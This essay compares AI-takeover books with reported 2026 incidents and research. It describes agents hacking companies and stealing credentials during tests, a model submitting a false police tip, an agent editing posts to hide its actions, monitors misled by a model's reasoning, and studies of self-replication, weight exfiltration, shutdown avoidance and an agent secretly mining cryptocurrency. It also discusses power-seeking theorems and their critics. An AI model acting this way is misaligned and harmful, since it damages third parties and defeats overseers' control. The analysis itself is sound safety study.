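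In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages on 18 July. On a Philadelphia police site, it invented a sighting connected with an unsolved murder and submitted it as a tip, which was hardly an act of persistence. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

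Anthropic judged that the October cases had done minimal harm. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot among the other companies that disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents in the same few months.

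### A warning, or an over-eager test-taker

Early reports of the Hugging Face break-in resembled the stories in these books. Cameron (2026) wrote in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok" and freed itself from confinement. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". Henrys reported in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said laboratories and governments needed ways to contain such systems and to warn the people they affect, but that none existed.

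Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed that the AI had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought it had simply cheated. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took a similar view of AISI's incident. She told Stokel-Walker that talk of AI going rogue can hide the human decisions that made these events possible. She worried more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

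OpenAI's figures support Woodward's account of the motive. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had solved 198 of them before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had already solved. Agents that wanted freedom for its own sake would have had the same reason to seek it during an easy task, though they would have had less time.

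By the end, most of the agents already had the answers by cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they had found them. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the continued attacks couldn't have raised their scores. Bostrom's paperclip machine, which endlessly rechecks its count, has the same fault on a much larger scale.

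Woodward's denial that the AI had rebelled is therefore closer to the books than it sounds, because Omohundro's chess robot doesn't rebel either. It resists being switched off so that it can keep playing chess, and the OpenAI agents sought internet access to do well on a test. Some of the agents also stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small, real example of instrumental convergence, since the agents stole logins as a means of getting a good mark.

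Woodward was also too generous when he said the AI did what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the test. One agent described the attack in its chain of thought as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Woodward was speaking in July, before OpenAI published that reasoning.

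The evidence about Mythos 5 is stronger. During AISI's test, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, which suggested an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode with a simulated internet. They added statements to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

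The model could therefore give the right answer and still do the wrong thing. Järviniemi and colleagues found many bad arguments in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, but no bad arguments that the maintainer was real, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. In July, Anthropic had said that its models attacked real companies because they mistook the companies for part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and, like Järviniemi and colleagues, described biased reasoning instead.

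These findings fit MIRI's old reply to Davis that a mind can understand morality without becoming moral. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect them of a mind that engineers had trained to succeed. But the findings don't show a general indifference to people. The same model obeyed the explicit prohibition in 22 of the 25 replays that included it, and in Anthropic's replays it stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays of AISI's incident, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Engineers may be able to reduce a fault that varies this much between models.

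### Where the events match the plot

| | In the takeover stories | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | A lasting aim that human control would obstruct | Mostly to finish a task that people had set |
| Persistence | One AI follows its plan for months or years | Single runs lasted hours or days, but later agents took up earlier ones' work |
| Concealment | The AI seems safe until it can't lose | One agent disguised its actions; most left a readable record |
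| Recovery of control | Impossible after the escape | People stopped the agents, sometimes after a long delay |

Real systems match the stories more closely on persistence than their short runs suggest. OpenAI's first clean-up failed because new agents rebuilt what the security team had wiped. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The activity could continue without any single agent having a long memory or a lasting plan. The books mostly overlook this possibility because they give the aim to one mind that persists.

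Unlike the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the systems of 2026 behaved badly in tests, and many wrote down what they were doing. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its four hacking incidents. The clearest exception is the agent in AISI's test. It edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it, and it considered coming back under a new name.

Bad reasoning can also defeat a monitor without any intent to deceive. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the record of Mythos 5's package attack, the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour. The newer monitor's failure is comparable to the way Sable's new concepts defeat Galvanic's alarm.

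In later models, the concealment may be closer to Bostrom's version. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Mythos 5 in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment. If so, its good behaviour in the replays is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

The biggest difference from the books is that people got control back, partly through luck. One of Anthropic's models stopped by itself once it identified the company it had broken into as real, but it carried on in most replays from the same point. The January incident went unnoticed until August, though nothing further came of it. A machine with a lasting aim would have used those seven months, but this model's activity ended with its test, and it had made no arrangement to continue. OpenAI and AISI could end their incidents by stopping the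 runs, because the models were still running on computers the testers controlled.

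## Self-replication, in the stories and in real systems

Stopping the runs would not have been enough if the models had set up working copies on other people's computers. Most takeover stories therefore include self-replication, but the word covers two processes. A program replicates when it copies its files to another computer and starts them there. A physical replicator, such as a bacterium, builds a copy of itself from raw material.

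| Story | Programs that copy themselves | Things that build more of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | The Busy Child makes a team of copies and hides others on cloud servers | Assemblers consume the Earth |
| *Superintelligence* | Possible, since the AI can steal computers | Perhaps, in weapons made by nanotechnology |
| *Life 3.0*, opening tale | None; the owners run Prometheus's small programs for it | None; the owners refuse it a robotic factory |
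| *Human Compatible* | Only in a film Russell mentions | None |
| *The Precipice* | Thousands of hidden copies, then a botnet | Not needed |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Copies of Sable plot together | A virus during the takeover, microscopic factories after it |
| *AI 2027*, "Race" ending | The company itself runs many thousands of copies | Robots and factories that build more of each other |

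A program can copy itself as fast as a network can carry the file, but it can't make the computer it needs. A physical replicator makes its own body, and how fast it can do so depends on how quickly it can collect energy and the right atoms.

### Sixty-nine billion in ten hours

The physical version owes most to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced general readers to nanotechnology. Drexler imagined a molecular machine of about a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. It adds a million atoms a second, roughly the speed of a fast enzyme, so it builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The two machines then build two more in the next 1,000 seconds, and so on. Ten hours contain 36 such rounds, which gives

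2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion replicators. Barrat gives almost the same total for ten hours, so he probably took it from Drexler and got the length of a round wrong.

Those 69 billion machines would be hard to see. If their atoms were carbon, they would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. If they kept copying themselves at the same rate, they would pass a tonne after 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after 38, though Drexler pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before then.

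Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food they too would outweigh the Earth within two days. In practice, they run out of food first. A replicator designed to use purified chemicals would have the same problem outside its container, and one that could live on soil or leaves would be much harder to design.

Energy is another limit. Suppose that building a kilogram of replicators takes 100 megajoules, about as much as three litres of petrol release. Growing from one tonne to two in 1,000 seconds would take 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. After fifteen more doublings, which would take just over four hours, the swarm would need more than 3 terawatts, nearly as much as all the world's power stations produce.

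Most of that energy would end up as heat, so a fast swarm would be easy to detect. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated in 2000 that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to consume all living things. That would still be a catastrophe, but people would have time to respond.

Errors also slow the growth. If any misplaced atom ruined a copy, a replicator that misplaced one atom in a billion would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and one that misplaced one in 100 million would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. A real machine could tolerate some mistakes and correct others, as living cells do, but checking also takes time and energy. These limits make the speed Barrat describes very unlikely, though they don't make a destructive replicator impossible.

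### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could never work. Smalley thought that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would need arms to hold every atom near the reaction. The arms would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

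Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. It would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and he noted that ribosomes already build proteins from instructions. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, so they can make flesh and wood but not steel or silicon chips. He also accused Drexler of frightening children.

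Ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow instructions, but not that other machines could do the same with diamond or metal. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurately such machines might work.

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that manufacturing with molecular precision would need self-replicating machines. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a desktop factory could do it with tiny tools fixed in place, using chemicals and instructions supplied from outside. One factory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow very fast, but no part of a factory could move about, live off natural materials or mutate. They wanted a ban on anything that could. They thought that runaway replicators would be hard to build and would bring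 little profit, and that ordinary weapons made with the technology were a bigger danger.

Barrat's book came out nine years after that paper. The paper gives good reason to think an accidental disaster is much less likely, but in Barrat's story the machine deliberately tricks people into building replicators. It would have to design them largely from scratch, because industry would have had little reason to develop them first.

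Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of this dispute by giving Sable a virus. A virus carries instructions and uses a cell's machinery to copy them, much as a program uses somebody else's computer. Viruses can spread around the world within months, though there are doubts about designing one like Sable's. If Smalley was right, Sable might never get its microscopic factories, but it would still control the Earth.

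### Copying onto a machine the testers supplied

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what any self-reproducing machine needs. As *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, the machine must contain a description of itself and use that description twice, first following it to build the offspring and then copying it into the offspring. A language model normally can't read its own weights, but an agent with access to the file that holds them can copy the file and start the copy. The copy is exact, so the errors that would trouble Drexler's replicators don't arise. Darwinian evolution doesn't occur either, because it needs imperfect copies.

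Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Each system consisted of a downloadable model and software that let it run commands, and had ten attempts to copy itself to a second machine. An attempt succeeded if the model and its software were running on that machine and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in seven of their ten attempts. One model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded three times.

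The models had a lot of help. The researchers told them to replicate and gave them the address and passkey of the second machine, which had a suitable chip. The models' weights were in a labelled folder, with scripts for starting them. The researchers had left some necessary programs off the installation list, so the models had to notice what was missing. The successful models did roughly what a competent technician does when installing complicated software. No model had to break in, pay for anything or hide, and a copy's reply to a greeting doesn't show that it could make another copy.

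In another trial, one model read that an upgrade would permanently shut it down and copied itself to a new server, although nobody had told it to replicate. Pan and colleagues present this as a spontaneous decision to survive. But the model's instructions were to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade, and copying itself was one way to do that.

AISI instead tested the steps separately, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. A model might have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

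The models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. Pan and colleagues' models had done well at installation, probably because the second machine was ready and unguarded. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If there were four independent stages and a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in reality, or that it would try.

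Some RepliBench results also allow repeated attempts. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts meets that standard. Outside a test, repeated failures at an identity check might attract attention before an attempt succeeded.

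### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the Berkeley group Palisade Research, combined the steps and added a break-in. They told each model to attack a particular server, take its login details and install a complete AI system there. They counted an attempt as a success when the new copy answered requests.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 and a small downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, both reached 33 per cent. These rates exclude runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in 15 per cent of all its runs. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so their scores measure how well they could break in and install an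 AI.

In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. Chains were much less reliable in the laboratory, where a larger Qwen model succeeded 19, 9 and 6 per cent of the time at the three steps. With one attempt at each step, it would complete the chain about once in a thousand tries.

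Every target had one deliberate weakness, no defences and a chip powerful enough to run the model. The instructions also named the target, but Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers would probably be the main bottleneck on the open internet. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable.

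Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where people work on AI, and that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. O'Reilly's objection is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for an AI company or a university laboratory, where large files attract less notice and suitable chips are more common.

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that devised a separate attack for each machine it met. It ran downloadable models on the computers it had taken over, so no AI company could cut it off. It spread across a test network of Windows and Linux machines and small connected devices by exploiting weaknesses common in real company networks. People had built and released the worm, and success in the test meant spreading it.

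All these tests measured whether AI could spread after people had set it to do so. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would choose to spread on its own. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite a study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

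In some of these tests, copying is part of the agent's task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an agent works in a system that regularly shuts down running services to save resources. An agent that makes extra copies there might be trying to survive, or just to keep a service available.

As the scores rose, the companies gave self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release, and that Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards.

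### What a copy needs to run on

A file of weights does nothing while it sits on a disk. To produce even one word, a computer must load the weights into fast memory and do billions of calculations with them. Each working copy therefore needs hardware that somebody has paid for.

Air and colleagues estimate that renting a chip large enough to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and the bill would double each time the number of copies doubled. To pay for themselves, the copies would have to earn more than their rent, as Prometheus's programs did while they had no competitors.

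Guan and colleagues point out that stolen hardware costs the thief nothing. However, little of it can run a capable model. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described a working prototype of malware that used an AI model on the victim's own computer, and compared the possible result to the "grey goo" of runaway nanomachines. It added that most computers had no model installed and no chip powerful enough to run one. The worms of earlier decades, by contrast, were tiny programs that almost any machine could run.

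An agent can also copy only its instructions and notes, without the large file of weights, and run them on a model that somebody else hosts. The forum essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses this method. It is much easier than copying the weights, but the agent then depends on a service that its provider can close. OpenAI's agents had already used messages to pass on what they had learned, without copying any weights, before and during the Hugging Face break-in.

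Anthropic's researchers looked at the cheapest hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got an AI system running on eight of nine types of hardware. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when each generation passed notes to the next, the model's success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. Exact copies can therefore improve by learning from earlier copies' mistakes.

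Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the cheapest devices, fifteen television boxes costing about $55 each, together ran a model at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-word page takes about half an hour.

Anthropic tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices with a way in deliberately left open. To succeed, a model had to get an AI system running on each device. GLM-5.2, a large model, did this on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on them. No other downloadable model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, including those small enough to fit on the devices.

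Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators might follow soon after. They expected the number of copies to double in a matter of days. At one doubling every three days, one copy would become about 131,000 in 51 days. That is far slower than Drexler's replicators, but fast enough to matter if owners don't know that their television boxes are infected.

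Even a large network of this kind would have little computing power. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of an existing botnet could hold about 133,000 copies, with the combined power of at most about 40 H100s, a chip common in data centres. Sable starts with 200,000 chips. If those were H100s, matching them would take about 665 million such copies, even if the copies could work together without any loss.

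Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a worm that could improvise and needed no central service might be hard to contain. Martin's criticism fits the results so far, since nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. Li's concern depends on a gap in ability that has been closing quickly, with Opus 4.6 improving on Opus 4 in nine months.

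Scarce hardware limits how many copies can run, but it does much less to stop a few from surviving. Ord's hidden backups need only disk space until something starts them again. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored computer cluster, because even the most advanced models are relatively small. It also accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. A few copies on a hidden cluster could be extremely hard to find, but they would need far more money, computers and human help to threaten everyone.

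## Taking control of resources: the argument and its critics

An AI needs electricity and chips to run, but in most of the books it takes far more than it needs. This follows from instrumental convergence, since energy, computers, money and land are useful for almost any goal. The worry is greatest for an AI with an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, which it could always achieve a little better. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's argument that even a machine with that goal would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, possibly including people.

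Such a machine could kill everyone without malice. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video in which he asked several of these authors about the worst case. According to the Japanese writer and translator yomoyomo (2026), Kokotajlo made a comparison much like Russell's with gorillas, saying that people have driven many species to extinction by destroying their habitats, without setting out to kill them. When one of Sanders's staff asked why nobody would just switch the AI off, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would spare people while it needed them, as Sable does, and would notice any attempt to switch it off.

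This argument claims that more resources would be useful to almost any AI, that an AI would seek them without limit, and that it could get them all. People often treat the first claim as if it established the second. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful too, but is unlikely to pursue it because he values his time more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that the value of a means depends on its drawbacks, any constraints and the alternatives.

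### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign the four end states random values, each is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is best three times in four. If the AI could reach 999 end states by staying on, that would be best 999 times in 1,000. The AI stays on because the outcome it values most is probably one it can reach only while running, not because it fears death.

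Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of the argument to clarify an old dispute. Before Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had imagined a machine that took over the planet to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics replied that people with such worries were treating machines as if they were human.

Their proof uses Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function assigns a value to every state, and an optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for good has a power of 1/2. An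 agent that can choose between two final states has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has a power of 3/4.

The result doesn't require random values. An AI might give shutdown 10 points and the other three end states 3, 2 and 1, so that it prefers to be off. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four states, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to a state that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that when one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, and perhaps more, at least as many assignments favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Many environments in which an agent can die or be switched off meet the theorem's technical conditions.

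One of their examples is Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. For an agent maximizing its long-run average reward, avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most ways of scoring the game, including many that look nothing like the real one. This preference for keeping options open can also be harmless. A robot crossing a room, for example, would tend to avoid smashing a vase because it couldn't undo the damage.

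Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that such agents would take resources from others, and they wrote that their results don't prove a superintelligence would seek power. Their agents are also perfect optimisers, whereas trained AI systems rarely find the best possible plan. In one environment they built, the move that gives an agent more power is best for only a third of random goals.

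### What the critics say the theorems leave out

Thorstad made an earlier version of this case in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). In the 2026 paper, he first objects that avoiding shutdown is much less than taking over the world. Turner and colleagues define power simply as the ability to achieve goals, so an AI could seek it to save the whales.

He also changes the example so that, instead of shutting down, the AI can enter Dreamland, a large network of states that it can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and staying out of it leads to three, an AI with random values would prefer Dreamland 97 times in 100. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most AIs would enter Dreamland, and engineers could remove the danger by giving them one. An intelligent machine would presumably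 see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, including whether it would resist shutdown.

This is a strong objection to the arithmetic, because the number of end states depends on how finely someone divides up the world. It is a weaker objection to Omohundro's simpler point that a chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off.

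Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and if he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most shufflings would make him a criminal of some kind. But these possibilities don't make him more likely to rob her, because he didn't get his good values by chance. Training might likewise give a machine good values. Turner and colleagues concede part of this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The dispute therefore returns to whether training can reliably produce good values, and Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers have very little control over the values it produces.

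Thorstad is more hopeful. Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence of what a model would do, since Mythos 5 carried out its attack even though it also usually gave the right answer when asked about it.

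Gallow assumes we know nothing about what an AI would want. He imagines a perfectly rational AI called Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would choose. In a one-off decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. For example, if she can keep calculating pi or stop to turn people into something more useful to her, she is no more likely to stop, since she may care about how she spends her time as well as about the outcome.

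When there are three or more acts to choose from, the choice is biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have one certain outcome, a third leads to one of two other outcomes with equal probability, and the value of each of the four outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1. The third act is best about 29 per cent of the time and each of the others about 35 per cent, because the third act's expected value is the average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme than a single one.

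Gallow found two other biases, towards keeping one's desires unchanged and towards acts that allow more choices later. The second is why staying on wins three times in four. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia's only wish is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources would delay her. A plan to seize power would give her more choices later but also leave more to chance. When a reader on an online forum asked about a particular case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

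Random desires are the right test for the argument that people should expect catastrophe by default because they know nothing about what a superintelligence would want, though Gallow acknowledges that they are an unrealistic model of an AI that engineers have trained for a job. His results give that argument only weak support. They don't show that a superintelligence would be safe, and even a modest chance of disaster may be far too high.

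Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea. He proves that several kinds of power are useful to most agents, but also that which of two situations gives more power sometimes depends on the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an AI rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An AI that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, because that guarantees success, while the other option would succeed only about 92 per cent of the time. An AI that likes only one outcome should raise that outcome's chance to 25 per cent, because ruling out a different outcome would raise it only to about 11 per cent.

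Near-absolute power is an exception. Almost any agent in Tarsney's model would want the ability to bring about nearly any outcome, and it might accept large sacrifices or risks to gain that ability if it would otherwise have little influence. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't gain that much power, the fact that power is useful is a much weaker basis for predicting what an agent will do. Whether an AI would try to take total control therefore depends partly on whether it could succeed.

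### Whether one AI could take everything

The economist Joshua Gans (2018) studied this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* with a model of a "jungle", an economy where agents get resources by strength instead of trade. Each agent can take everything that weaker agents own without using up any of its own resources. If a paperclip-making AI is stronger than every person, and could turn any additional resources into more paperclips, it takes everything.

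A new AI would have no strength, so Gans then assumes that it must use resources to become stronger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten people own 10 tonnes of metal each. If the AI uses 2 tonnes to overpower each person, it eventually takes everyone's metal. If it needs 2 tonnes for the first person, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on, it would use as much metal on the fifth as it would gain, so it has no reason to continue. The AI must also already have the resources it uses for each conquest, so it has to get its first ones without using any, perhaps by persuading somebody to hand them over.

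Gans's main result depends on the assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose goal is power. The paperclip AI then has the same control problem as the people who built it. A power-seeking AI would be stronger and would keep every resource for gaining more power, leaving nothing for paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches one on. It still builds research AIs, because they can't take anything from it by force, and it gets its metal by trading with people, who end up no worse off.

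In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable has the same worry but takes over the world anyway, so its caution doesn't save anybody.

The main weakness, which Gans identifies himself, is that an AI that can improve itself and keep its original goal needs no separate successor, so the catastrophe is possible again. Copying raises a similar difficulty because an exact copy has the same goal as the original, which gives the AI less reason to fear it. Many copies acting together could also be strong even if none is stronger than the first. The model leaves this out because it doesn't allow alliances. It also excludes alliances between people, which makes conquest look easier than it would be.

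*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts disagree about whether there will be a single winner. Some expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and its rivals will keep growing until the leader can build weapons that disarm everybody else cheaply. Others expect AI to take over much of people's work without giving anyone that kind of military advantage. The short lead that Lifland and Kokotajlo found in early 2026 fits the second view better.

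Competition among many AIs would make it harder for one of them to take everything, but it would not necessarily protect people. In Kokotajlo's comparison, many competing farmers and companies each cleared some land, and together they left the animals without most of their habitat. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar route to extinction, in which AI systems gradually replace people throughout the economy, politics and society without a sudden takeover.

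One side can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, which gives each of them complete power over the order. People and AIs could share power in this way if they wanted the same things, but they would be competing for the same land and electricity if they wanted different things.

### The machine as monopolist

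Some critics think the greedy machine in these books is modelled on the businesses around the authors. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up destroying civilisation. Chiang thought every technology start-up would like to behave this way, growing exponentially and crushing its competitors until it had a monopoly. He called corporations machines with no insight (quoted in Salon, 2017) and wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Boucher). He later extended the point to technology in general, telling an interviewer that most fears about it are really fears about how capitalism will use it (University of Notre Dame, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

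The science writer Adam Becker made a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in an *Atlantic* review, which Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* cites as "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". According to yomoyomo's summary, Becker drew on Chiang and argued that a superintelligence that seeks power and resources and removes people to protect itself has the desires of a billionaire.

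Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answered Chiang that a resemblance between corporations and a dangerous AI doesn't show that such an AI is impossible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that people will never build one. The argument that an AI would take control of resources also doesn't assume that it has human motives. Omohundro's chess robot has no ambition, and Turner and colleagues trace power-seeking to the structure of the environment, in which a running machine can reach more outcomes than one that is off.

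This is a good defence of the claim that resources are useful, but a weaker defence of the claim that an AI would seek them without limit. When Gallow dropped every assumption about the AI's goals, the bias towards acquiring resources disappeared. It returns only if we assume an open-ended goal and few competing values, and Chiang and Becker can reasonably ask where that assumption comes from. One answer is that companies train AI systems to succeed at tasks and may build their own priorities into them. If so, the resemblance Chiang sees between AI and companies would have a cause, and his comparison would be a reason to worry.

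### Agents that took what nobody had offered

The clearest real case comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on a model called ROME, reports that an agent in training used some of the chips meant for that training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer, which can let someone in past defences that block incoming traffic. Alibaba first noticed the problem through its security monitoring, having seen no sign of it in the training figures. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that the agent's task authorised neither action.

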